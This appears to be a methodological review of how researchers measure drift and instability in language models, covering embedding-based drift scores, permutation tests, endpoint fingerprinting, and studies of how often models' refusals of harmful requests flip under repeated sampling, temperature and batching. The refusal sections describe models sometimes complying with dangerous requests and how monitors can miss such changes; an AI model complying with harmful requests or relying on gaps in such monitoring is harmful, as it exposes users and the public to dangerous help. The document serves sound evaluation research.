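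All the evidence for the index is simulated. Rath modeled 847 workflows with "behavioral characteristics" attributed to GPT-4 and two Claude models. In the simulation, nearly half the agents drifted by 600 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of tasks compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures follow from the simulation's assumptions. The p-values, all below 0.001, don't make the figures more informative about real systems, since a simulation can produce as many cases as its designer wants. Rath discloses the simulation in the abstract, but the limitations section refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of 18 months, which a reader could easily mistake for field data.

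A useful test of the index would record how far it falls over several hundred interactions with a real, unaltered system. Without that baseline, there is no way to tell whether 0.75 is a sensible threshold.

### Whether agreement between encoders rules out noise

Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) address the objection that drift scores measure sampling noise in *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*. Their score, Prompt-Based Semantic Shift (PBSS), is the cosine distance between a model's answers to two paraphrases of the same request. They wrote paraphrases for ten tasks and tested nine models at temperatures 0.2 and 1.3. Average scores ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5 to 0.65 for the older GPT-Neo.

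They write that "this drift is not noise," arguing that three encoders rank the models in nearly the same order and that the pattern appears at both temperatures. If the score reflected only quirks of the prompts, they would expect the encoders to disagree and the results to change with temperature.

The agreement between encoders does not support this conclusion. Suppose rewording had no effect, and GPT-Neo simply gave more varied answers than GPT-3.5 to any prompt, even the same prompt repeated. Every reasonable encoder would then give GPT-Neo the higher score, because all the encoders process the same answers. Decoding randomness differs between models and produces real differences in the text, which a second encoder will also detect.

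The argument from temperature is better. Decoding randomness shrinks at low temperatures, so a distance that persists at 0.2 is probably due in part to the wording. Nicholson's results at temperature 0 also support this. But this evidence shows only that rewording has some effect, not how much of a score of 0.42 it explains. At temperature 1.3 the noise floor is likely high, and PBSS has no way to subtract it. In its matrix of distances between prompts, the distance from a prompt to itself is zero by definition, although two answers to that prompt would usually differ.

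Li and colleagues' significance tests don't fill the gap, because they test whether models differ from one another, and models with different noise floors would pass. The evidence that the models differ is also weaker in places than the summary suggests. For the two largest models at temperature 0.2, the three encoders gave p-values of 0.095, 0.24 and 0.11, none of them significant, but the "combined" test gave 0.010. Its test statistic, 6.62, is close to the sum of the three separate ones (6.70), as one would expect if the test counted each answer as three separate answers.

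Similar encoders, like the two metrics inside *DRIFTLENS*, hardly count as different methods by Campbell and Fiske's standard. Li and colleagues used three encoders from the Sentence-BERT family and compared the embeddings from each with the same cosine formula. Such encoders are also likely to make some of the same errors. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, for example, similarity rose with text length under both encoders tested.

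Li and colleagues also report that each encoder produced a distinct heatmap, a chart showing which paraphrases led to divergent answers. So the encoders agreed on which models vary most but not on which rewordings cause the variation. This disagreement matters because PBSS is supposed to measure the effect of rewording.

Evaluators could check for drift more independently by asking people whether the advice had changed, or by comparing final answers with a key. To separate the effect of rewording from randomness, they also need several answers to each paraphrase, so they can compare the distances between answers to different paraphrases with the distances between answers to the same paraphrase.

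### Length and style

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested eight models on 11,465 questions with known answers in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. The models answered once in full sentences and once in a telegraphic style, without articles, conjunctions or prepositions. The researchers always took the most likely token, so decoding randomness had little effect.

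Accuracy mostly held up in the six models classed as non-reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 97.1% in full sentences and 97.4% in telegraphic style, though a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 82.4% to 72.3%. The text scores changed substantially, with an average cosine similarity between the two versions of 0.725 with the MiniLM encoder and 0.904 with e5. These would be drift scores of 0.275 and 0.096. An instruction to write tersely produced this apparent drift, and its size differed almost threefold between the encoders.

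The study's main measure used a model to check whether each of two texts implies the other. In 51.9% of telegraphic answers from those six models, the final answer was correct but the text no longer matched the full-sentence version. One question asked whether a Harry Potter attraction is a roller coaster. In full sentences, Qwen2.5-VL-7B cited a passage that calls it an indoor steel roller coaster and answered yes. In telegraphic style it wrote only "Yes," which is a loss only for a reader who wanted the reasoning.

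Adeyemi and colleagues conclude that length doesn't explain the mismatch. When they cut each full-sentence answer to the length of its telegraphic counterpart, the mismatch rose from 51.9% to 80.4%. But the full-sentence answers put their conclusion on the last line, so cutting them short often removes it. For GPT-4o on the mathematics problems, the mismatch rose from 18.3% to 92.0%, as one would expect if a complete solution were compared with the opening steps of another. The experiment shows convincingly that length and style together change text scores while correctness stays the same, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of style.

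*U-Space* (2026) isolates length better. It examines scores of a model's uncertainty, holding the question and answer fixed while lengthening the reasoning between them without adding relevant information. Some scores rose and others fell, depending on how they combined values from individual tokens. One common score, the total log-probability of an answer, adds a negative number for each token, so longer answers look less certain even when every token is equally probable. *UMAS* (2026) shows that such a score can appear to work because of length. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, answer length alone separated correct from incorrect answers at 66.3. Among answers of similar length, that figure dropped to 56.0.

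Length doesn't always affect scores much. In *RECOM* (2026), which compares models' replies to Reddit questions with human ones, length typically accounted for only about 7% of the variation in similarity scores. The prompt asked for fewer than 50 words, which limits the effect length can have. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found no recurring link between uncertainty scores and length, even on a dataset where one model's rate of false statements rose from 27% in its shortest answers to 85% in its longest.

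Embedding similarity tends to rise with length, so shorter answers would look more diverse even if nothing else about them had changed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that five ways of rephrasing prompts all made a model's answers more diverse. It rules out length as the cause partly because the phrasing with the largest gain made answers about 26% shorter, but that shortening could itself have raised measured diversity. The phrasing that tripled the median length is better evidence, because diversity rose even though longer answers tend to look more similar.

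### Energy distance and the permutation test

Subtracting the noise floor requires several answers from each version of the model. The energy distance does this by the same logic as Gao and colleagues' measure, with distances in place of similarities. It is twice the average distance between the two sets of answers minus the average distance within each set:

$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y) = 2\,\mathrm{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathrm{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathrm{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

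Here $X$ and $X'$ are two independent answers from the old version, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are two from the new one.

With finite samples, even an unchanged model rarely scores exactly zero, so the evaluator needs to know how large a distance could arise by chance. In a permutation test, the evaluator pools all the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the distance, perhaps a thousand times. If the versions are identical, the original split is equivalent to a random one. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a distance at least as large as the original split does.

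The toy model from earlier, which completes "The dog chased" with "cat", "ball" or "car", shows how this works. Suppose an evaluator collects three sets of 100 completions from this model, two at temperature 1 and one at temperature 0.5. The counts below are invented but close to the counts expected from the model's probabilities.

| Sample | cat | ball | car |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: temperature 1 | 66 | 24 | 10 |
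| B: temperature 1 again | 62 | 27 | 11 |
| C: temperature 0.5 | 86 | 12 | 2 |

Let the distance between two answers be 0 if they are the same word and 1 if they are different words. The calculation does not compare an answer with itself.

| Comparison | Between samples | Within A | Within the other | Energy distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: no change | 0.5150 | 0.5018 | 0.5360 | −0.0078 | about 0.8 |
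| A and C: temperature only | 0.4016 | 0.5018 | 0.2481 | 0.0533 | about 0.002 |

A naive drift score would report the average distance between samples, which ranks the two cases in the wrong order. The distance is 0.52 when nothing changed and 0.40 when the temperature was lower, because answers at the lower temperature cluster on "cat". Subtracting the distances within each sample corrects this. The unchanged model then scores slightly below zero, which can happen by chance in finite samples, and the model with the lower temperature scores clearly higher.

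Sample size matters as much here as it does for simple rates. If the evaluator had collected only ten answers at each temperature and found 7, 2 and 1 at the higher one and 9, 1 and 0 at the lower, the proportions would have been about the same as in the larger sample. But 58% of random divisions of the answers would have produced a distance at least as large, so the test would have missed the change in the model's settings.

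The choice of distance between vectors also affects which changes the energy distance can detect. With straight-line distance, the energy distance is zero only if the two distributions match. With one minus the cosine, it reduces to the squared distance between the average directions of the two sets. Two sets of answers with the same average but a different spread of opinions around it could then score zero.

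### Monitoring an endpoint

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built Stability Monitor, which uses the energy distance to monitor an endpoint, the address through which a provider serves a model. It sends 800 requests for very short answers to a fixed set of prompts, embeds the answers, and stores them as a fingerprint. Every few hours it takes another fingerprint and compares it with the first by adding up the energy distances for each prompt and running a permutation test.

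An evaluator who tested every three hours and treated each p-value below 0.05 as a change would get a false alarm every two or three days from a model that never changed. To avoid this, Leshin and colleagues combine the results over time using e-values, measures of evidence that average no more than 1 when nothing has changed. A large accumulated total is then unlikely for an unchanged model, however often the evaluator tests. When the total passes a threshold, the system records a change and starts again from a new baseline.

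To test it, Leshin and colleagues ran models on their own endpoint and made one change at a time. They swapped Qwen for Llama, replaced one Qwen version with the next, changed the software that runs the model, and stored a model's weights at lower numerical precision (quantization). The system detected each of these changes at the next fingerprint. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. The system raised one alarm per change and none before or after. These are good positive controls, although a short period without alarms reveals little about how often false alarms occur over months.

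The system also found differences between commercial providers. In November 2025 it monitored several companies that served the same open model, Kimi-K2. Almost every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered an alarm, while the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. In December an alarm went off for another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed, giving evidence of a change that didn't depend on the statistics.

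All these detections are successes for a customer who wants to know whether an endpoint still behaves as it did during testing. A new chip or a lower temperature can break software that depends on the model. Leshin and colleagues also note that earlier safety checks may no longer apply after an unannounced change, so an alarm is a good reason to run them again.

The same system would fail on discriminant validity as a measure of a model's disposition, such as its willingness to refuse dangerous requests. It raises an alarm when temperature or precision changes, whether or not refusals have changed, and DeepInfra's record would imply that Kimi-K2's disposition changed several times a day. The permutation test doesn't prevent this, because it controls false alarms about whether the answers differ, and in these cases they do. The system could also miss a model becoming much more willing to help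 with dangerous requests if its short answers to ordinary prompts stayed the same.

### How much depends on the encoder and the distance

Rauba and colleagues at the University of Cambridge apply a permutation test to changes in the prompt as well as the model. They sample answers to the original and altered prompts, then compute two sets of similarity scores, one among the original answers and one between the original and altered answers. Their test statistic, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the two sets differ. They shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores because scores that share an answer are not independent.

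In one experiment, researchers asked a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. They expected roles such as comedian or child to change the answers, and medical roles such as doctor or nurse not to. For GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, while two of the four other roles did. The medical roles still produced divergences of 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.32 for the comedian. A divergence of 0.22 therefore means very little without the permutation test, which shows how much divergence to expect from chance alone.

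Whether the four medical roles showed a significant effect depended on the encoder and the distance measure. None did with OpenAI's older Ada encoder, but all four did with three other encoders. Switching from Jensen-Shannon divergence to energy distance in the same experiment also made all four significant. Rauba and colleagues correctly stress that the overall pattern holds, since the comedian and the child stand out under most choices. But an auditor who had to give a yes or no answer about the medical roles would have given opposite answers depending on those choices.

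The significant results for the medical roles may be real. Telling a model to act as a doctor probably does alter its wording a little, and a sensitive enough test will detect that. With enough answers, almost any change to a prompt or a server becomes statistically significant. But the medical roles changed the text much less than the other roles did, with an energy distance of 0.01 for each, compared with 0.11 for the comedian and 0.14 for the child.

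In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked models for heart-disease advice and altered either an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's name, or a relevant one, such as cholesterol. On their conference poster, they report how often the test detected the relevant changes when they allowed it to flag 5% of the irrelevant ones. The best rate was 23%, for Mistral-7B. The rate for GPT-3.5 was 4%, which is no better than chance. They take these rates to show that some models respond to the right details more reliably than others. The rates could equally reflect the encoder, because two long lists of lifestyle advice that differ only in whether they recommend a statin will have similar embeddings, although that difference may be the most important thing in the answer.

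An evaluator who cares about one kind of behavior can keep the permutation test and change what it compares. For example, each answer can be labeled as refusing or complying, with a distance of 1 between different labels and 0 between identical ones. The energy distance then equals twice the squared difference between the two refusal rates, so a fall from 45% to 30% gives 2 × 0.15², or 0.045. A change of temperature affects this score only if it changes how often the model refuses. A long refusal counts the same as a short one, as long as length doesn't influence the labeling.

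## Refusals that flip when the same prompt is repeated

Labeling answers as refusing or complying also lets an evaluator score stability simply, by sending the same harmful request many times and checking whether the label changes. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, did this with 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each temperature. (A seed is the number that starts the software's sequence of random draws, so a new seed normally gives a new answer.) Each model gave 20 answers per request, for a total of 70,080 answers.

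A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled every answer as refusing, complying or partial, meaning limited help with warnings. Larsen's Safety Stability Index for a prompt $p$ is the share of answers that carry the commonest label:

$$\mathrm{SSI}(p) = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of answers with label $c$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. One request for copyrighted text got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8. The flip rate, a looser measure, is the percentage of prompts whose answers received more than one label.

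| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

When temperature increases from 0 to 1.0, the average flip rate rises from 7.8% to 19.4% and the average index falls from 0.977 to 0.942. Both measures use the same answers, but the flip rate makes the effect of temperature look much larger.

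### What the index adds to the compliance rate

If the judge used only two labels and the model complied in a fraction $p$ of its answers, the index would be the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Compliance rates of 10% and 90% would both give an index of 0.9, so a reader couldn't tell from the index whether the model mostly complied or mostly refused.

For safety, it matters whether a model consistently refuses or consistently complies, but the index is the same for both. A model that complied with all 876 requests every time would have a perfect index of 1.0. The index also can't serve as a drift score for refusal, because it would stay the same if an update raised compliance with a request from 10% to 90%. In Larsen's results, Gemma was the most stable model (0.965) but refused least often (78.5% of answers), while Qwen 3 refused most often (92.5%) and tied for the lowest index (0.938).

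Larsen finds that, within each model, prompts with higher compliance rates have a lower index, with rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70, and infers that models "waver" more on borderline requests. The index's formula produces part of this correlation. With two labels and no prompt above 50% compliance, the correlation would be exactly −1 for any model whose compliance rate varied between prompts. The partial label weakens the correlation but doesn't remove it. If a model complies with a request 20% of the time, no label can cover more than 80% of the answers, so the index can't exceed 0.8. The correlation does show that some prompts get mixed answers, since the index would be 1.0 for every prompt if repeated answers to a prompt always got the same label, but the compliance rates already show this.

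Larsen also reports that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B agrees with the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. This is not separate evidence of instability either. The chance that a randomly chosen answer carries the commonest label is the index itself, so the 92.5% is simply the average index. (It differs slightly from the 0.944 that Larsen gives elsewhere for this model because a different judge labeled the answers.)

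### How flip rates grow with the number of answers

The flip rate depends heavily on how many answers the evaluator collects. If a model complies with probability $p$ and its answers are independent, the chance of seeing both labels at least once in $n$ answers is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 5% chance of complying with a prompt, it will refuse five times out of five with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.774. The chance that it complies all five times is negligible, so about 23% of five-answer tests will show a flip. With 20 answers, the chance that it refuses every time falls to 0.358, and about 64% of tests will show a flip.

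| Chance of compliance | True index | Flip in 2 answers | Flip in 5 | Flip in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 2% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 10% | 23% | 64% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 32% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 94% | over 99% |

In Larsen's table, the last column uses 20 answers per prompt and the others use five, so its figures would be higher even if temperature had no effect. Two laboratories could test the same model on equally risky prompts and report 23% from five answers and 64% from 20.

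The index is less sensitive to the number of answers, but small samples still inflate it. If a prompt has a 50% chance of compliance, its true index is 0.50, but the measured index averages 0.69 with five answers and 0.59 with 20 because one label usually leads by chance.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Same Patient, Different Order*, which tests models as clinical agents that look up patients and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. They ran each task five times and counted the tasks where the orders differed between any two runs. Adding runs can raise this count but never lower it, so they also report the share of pairs of runs that differ. With Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7, the orders differed at least once on 10 of the 20 tasks that involved an order, but in only 29% of pairs of runs.

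This pairwise rate estimates the same quantity whether the evaluator has five answers or 50, but the estimate is more precise with more answers. The two-answer column of the table gives the true value of that quantity. The 20 answers to Larsen's copyright request form 190 pairs. In 113 of those pairs, the two answers have different labels, so the rate is 0.59.

### Mixed temperatures and partial answers

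Combining temperatures also counts differences between settings as instability. If a model always refused a request at temperatures 0 and 0.3 and always complied at 0.7 and 1.0, its index would be 0.5, even though its answer would never change at a fixed temperature.

Larsen also reports each temperature separately, which lets us bound how much combining temperatures raises the flip rate. Any prompt that flips at one temperature also flips when the temperatures are combined. For Llama, 23.6% of prompts flip at temperature 1.0 alone, so combining temperatures adds at most 3.7 points to its 27.3% total. For Qwen 3, the combined rate is 9.1 points above the highest single-temperature rate, a gap of about a third of the total. Part of that gap must come from sampling each prompt 20 times instead of five, which gives it more chances to flip.

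The partial label has a larger effect. When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. Under that rule, a prompt flips only if the model fully complies in some answers and not in others. More than half of the original flips were therefore on prompts where the model moved only between refusing and giving limited help with warnings. Some limited help is dangerous, so an evaluator could reasonably count these flips. But someone who reads that a quarter of refusal decisions flip would expect more serious changes than these.

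More flips don't necessarily mean more harm, either. Flips were most common at temperature 1.0 for three of the four models, but compliance was lowest at that setting, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that answers there may have been too incoherent to count as helping.

### Judges that change their minds

A label can flip because the judge gives the same answer a different label when it grades it again. Larsen ran the Claude judge at its default temperature of 1.0, so decoding randomness also affected its verdicts, and randomness in a judge is measurement error.

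At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five character-for-character identical answers to 154 of the 876 prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels on 9 of these (5.8%). The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at that temperature. This test can't detect judge errors on the other 722 prompts, where the answers differed. If the judge was equally inconsistent there, it would account for about 51 of the 81 flips, although the rate could differ for other kinds of answers. Llama gave five identical answers to 643 prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels on only one of them, so an error rate measured on one model's answers can't be assumed for another's.

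Judges also disagree with one another. Llama 3.1 70B, a second judge running at temperature 0, gave Llama 3.1 8B a flip rate of 32%, compared with 27.3% from Claude. The two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of 35,005 answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5, but most of those answers were plain refusals. Of the 2,915 answers that Claude labeled as complying, the Llama judge agreed on only 1,417. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that judges disagreed with each other more than with themselves. A judge at temperature 1 agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. The paper warns that the choice of judge may be a bigger problem than a single judge's randomness.

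When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen rightly does not treat this drop as the judges' share of the noise, because the models' answers and the judges' verdicts are both likely to vary in borderline cases. Estimating each share requires collecting repeated answers to the same prompt and judging each answer more than once.

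Automated scoring without a language model can have the same fault. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) searched for refusals that changed at temperature 0 when the server processed prompts in different batches. A manual review of 63 candidate flips found 17 real changes in behavior and 46 scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scoring software no longer recognized. This correction lowered the estimated rate of changed safety labels in three small models from 0.51% to about 0.16%. Only one person reviewed the flips, so the corrected rate is rough.

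### Answers that differ at temperature zero

At temperature 0 the software makes no random draws, so the seed has no effect. Larsen's five seeds at that setting were therefore five reruns under the same conditions, and the flip rates of 4.9% to 12.0% are a noise floor for five answers per prompt. Judge error explains some of these flips, but the answers themselves also varied. Llama gave identical answers in all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%.

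Kadadekar tested whether batching, which made He's Feynman answers diverge, could also change refusals. Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had previously changed at temperature 0. With standard serving software, 22 labels changed again, but with batch-independent routines like He's, no labels or text changed. Because the cases were chosen for their instability, the result is strong evidence about what caused these flips but not about how common flips are. It also covers only small models on one type of chip.

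In another of Kadadekar's experiments, which covered 15 models, refusal labels flipped more often in models whose text changed more often under batching (a correlation of 0.91). Kadadekar recommends using text changes as an early warning. Part of this correlation is also built in, because a fixed scoring rule can give a different label only if the text has changed.

Models can give repeatable answers at temperature 0 under the right conditions. Bellibatlu and colleagues served their models on a single local machine, one request at a time, and got the same text in all 20 repetitions of each prompt they checked. When they sent other requests at the same time, 4 of 12 combinations of model, prompt and settings produced more than one text. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives repeatable answers even on a shared server,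 though this slows it by about 34% on average. The software can also repeat answers at higher temperatures if the seed is fixed, but five runs with the same seed would then be copies of one answer and couldn't be used to estimate how often the model refuses.

### BenchDrift and the effect of rewording

BenchDrift, the tool behind *The Wording Effect*, relies on temperature 0 to rule out noise. It rewrites each benchmark problem in about 20 ways on average, and one language model checks that the correct answer is unchanged. The model under test answers each version once. A problem counts as drifting if any rewording turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. About 75% of problems drifted, on average, across eight models and three benchmarks.

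Larsen's results show that temperature 0 does not rule out noise for two of the models BenchDrift tests, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the same serving software, vLLM. Larsen's prompts were harmful requests, while BenchDrift uses mathematics and general knowledge questions. Mathematics answers also vary at temperature 0, however. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), an untrained model answered 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature 0, and 15 of its answers changed between right and wrong. On one problem, the two answers matched for 1,523 characters and then diverged mid-sentence.

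Overall accuracy can hide such changes because gains and losses cancel. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, an earlier version of the paper on numerical nondeterminism cited above, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Across these combinations, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Someone who checked only accuracy could conclude that repetition hardly matters, even if many individual answers had changed.

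BenchDrift is more exposed to this noise than an ordinary accuracy score because it marks a problem as drifting if any one of about 20 comparisons shows a flip. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen 3 8B twice at temperature 0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2.2% of outcomes changed. At that rate, comparing one answer with 20 others would produce at least one flip on roughly 4% to 21% of problems, even if rewording had no effect. The lower figure assumes that all the instability comes from a few problems that the model gets right half the time, and the higher one assumes that all problems are equally unstable.

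BenchDrift reports flips on 84% of problems for the same model and benchmark, far more than this noise could cause. The noise could be higher in BenchDrift's own setup, where the model answered only 48% of the original problems correctly. Asking each original question 20 more times would have measured that noise.

Faghih and colleagues ran that kind of control at temperature 0.7. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks in seven wordings, five times per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness significantly more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen 3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, answers differed in correctness 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% of the time within the same wording. So rewording matters, as *The Wording Effect* maintains, but more than a third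 of that 17.2% would have occurred without it.

Like Larsen's flip rates, BenchDrift's rates depend on the number of attempts. Testing five rewordings of each problem identifies 74% of the problems that drift under the full set, while testing one identifies only 30%. The number of rewordings per problem ranges from 3 to 92 and tends to be higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, than on the two mathematics benchmarks. A higher drift rate on MMLU could therefore reflect more attempts.

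One of the main findings of *The Wording Effect* is that rewording helps weak models more than it hurts them, and hurts strong models more than it helps them. The difference between losses and gains has a correlation of 0.98 with original accuracy. Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. GPT-OSS-20B got 94.8% of the GSM8K problems right in their original wording, so rewording could lower its accuracy by up to 94.8 points but raise it by no more than 5.2. Even if rewording had no effect and the flips came entirely from unstable answers, a model with high accuracy would tend to lose more than it gained.

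### Instability as a fact about the model

The instability can still be real despite these problems with the scores. If a model running at temperature 0.7 refuses a request for dangerous instructions half the time, about half the people who ask will get them, though a single test at temperature 0 might make the refusal look reliable. Larsen's argument against relying on a single answer is sound for any model that will run at a higher temperature.

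The clinical agents show the same problem outside refusals. At temperature 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order in at least one of five runs on 43 tasks. On 26 of them, it placed the order in only some runs, despite having the same patient and instructions. On 22 of the 43, the orders differed between runs but the benchmark gave every run a failing grade. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested only small models and make no claim about how common this is elsewhere. A hospital would still want to know about this inconsistency before trusting such an agent, and averaging across runs would hide it.

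*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) treats the loss of refusals at high temperature as a fault to fix. Its method generates the first few tokens at temperature 0 to check whether the model starts to refuse, and samples at the higher temperature only if it doesn't. This assumes that developers want the answer given at temperature 0. If the model would comply at temperature 0 but refuse in most sampled answers, the method has no refusal to preserve.

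Larsen's advice on sample size is less useful for catching rare failures. Larsen recommends collecting enough answers to recover the majority label, which means at least three per prompt when combining temperatures and ten for stricter work. But if a model complies with a request 40% of the time, its majority label is "refuse", and more answers will only make the evaluator surer of that label, when the result that matters for safety is the 40% compliance rate.

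The compliance rate for each prompt, measured at the temperature people will use, keeps that information, but it needs an error margin. If a model refuses a prompt 20 times out of 20, it has a perfect index and no flips, yet at 95% confidence its chance of complying could be as high as 14%.

Stability also varies with the subject of the request. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A model that sometimes reproduces song lyrics raises a different concern from one that sometimes explains how to build a weapon, but the average index counts both equally. Two sets of harmful prompts could therefore give the same model quite different stability scores because one contains more copyright requests.

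## Drift in reasoning and persona, tested with controls

Labels such as "refuses" and "complies" describe a whole answer, so they miss changes in the model's reasoning. *DRIFTLENS*, a framework from researchers at Amazon, tests for such changes in assistants that remember facts about their users. An assistant that has stored "I have a distinctive nose" may add that sentence to later questions that have nothing to do with noses. The researchers assembled 422 questions, such as workplace disputes and dilemmas between friends, that have no objectively correct answer and should be answered the same way no matter who asks. If adding a fact about the user changes the reasoning, they count the change as unwanted drift.

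### From written steps to a drift score

The model under test writes its reasoning as separate steps. A second model, the labeler (Qwen3-235B), assigns each step to one of 11 value categories, such as "ethical responsibility" or "pleasure and enjoyment", so each answer becomes a short sequence of categories. The researchers then compare the sequence for the plain question with the one for the question plus the added fact.

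Their first score uses dynamic time warping (DTW), which pairs up the steps of two sequences in order and lets one step pair with several neighboring steps in the other sequence. The score is the smallest possible number of mismatched pairs, divided by the number of steps in the longer sequence. For sequences $v$ and $u$ with $n$ and $m$ steps, and a pairing $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{DTW} = \frac{\min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}\mathbf{1}[v_i\neq u_j]}{\max(n,m)}$$

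The second score, the Sequence Recurrence Index (SRI), averages two distances. One is the edit distance $\mathrm{ED}$, the number of steps one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, again divided by the longer length. The other compares the histograms $h_v$ and $h_u$, which record the share of steps in each category and ignore their order:

$$\mathrm{SRI} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{ED}(v,u)}{\max(n,m)} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(h_v,h_u)}{\log 2}}$$

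Here $\mathrm{JSD}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Both scores run from 0, for no drift, to 1.

In one example from the paper, a user asks how to tactfully advise a balding man to shave his head. Without any stored fact, the labeler put all three steps under cultural respect (C C C). With the sentence about the distinctive nose, it put the third step under social equity (C C E). The E has to pair with at least one C, so DTW is 1/3, or 0.33. Replacing one of three steps also gives an edit distance of 0.33. The histograms change from all C to two thirds C and one third E, a distance of 0.44. SRI is the average of 0.33 and 0.44, or 0.39.

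The table compares four sequences with C C C. The first two come from the paper, with D standing for emotional depth, and the last two are invented.

| New sequence | DTW | Edit distance | Histogram distance | SRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C E | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| D D D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C C C E | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| C C C C C C | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The last row shows that SRI rises when a model makes the same kind of point in six steps instead of three. In the third row, one extra step raises both scores even though the original reasoning is intact. A model could produce this pattern by adding a sentence that acknowledges the user's situation. *DRIFTLENS* divides by the length of the longer sequence, but its main text and appendices include no other control for answer length or number of steps in the drift scores. The researchers could have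 reported how many steps each condition produced, or compared only answers with equal numbers of steps.

### Prefixes that should and should not matter

The negative control adds text with no content, such as a space, three dots or "Hi." The positive control describes a major event in the user's life, such as a divorce or a serious illness. The test condition adds a fact about the user from one of ten categories, including age, occupation and disability. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scores rose above the noise floor as follows.

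| Added text | Typical length | Rise in DTW | Rise in SRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless prefix | One character or word | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| User attribute | One sentence | 30–50% | 20–35% |
| Life event | Two or three sentences | 77.8% | 51.1% |

For the much smaller Qwen3-4B, meaningless prefixes raised DTW by 2.0% and life events by 23.2%. On both models, only the rise from life events was highly significant.

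The researchers conclude that their framework "does not respond to content-free prompt changes," but a non-significant result cannot establish that. If the 95% confidence interval around the 11.3% rise is roughly symmetric and includes zero, it must also extend to at least 22.6%, which is three quarters of the smallest rise from a user attribute. The data are therefore compatible with both no effect and a sizable one. An equivalence bound would have given the largest effect of meaningless text that the data still allow. The result for Qwen3-4B is more reassuring because the estimate is close to zero.

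The researchers also compared user attributes directly with meaningless prefixes, and the attributes caused significantly more drift on all four models tested. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the negative control being exactly zero. The effect sizes below are for SRI and measure the rise over the noise floor in standard deviations, with the range covering the ten categories.

| Model | Effect of user attributes |
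|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.75–0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77–0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37–0.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.35–0.49 |

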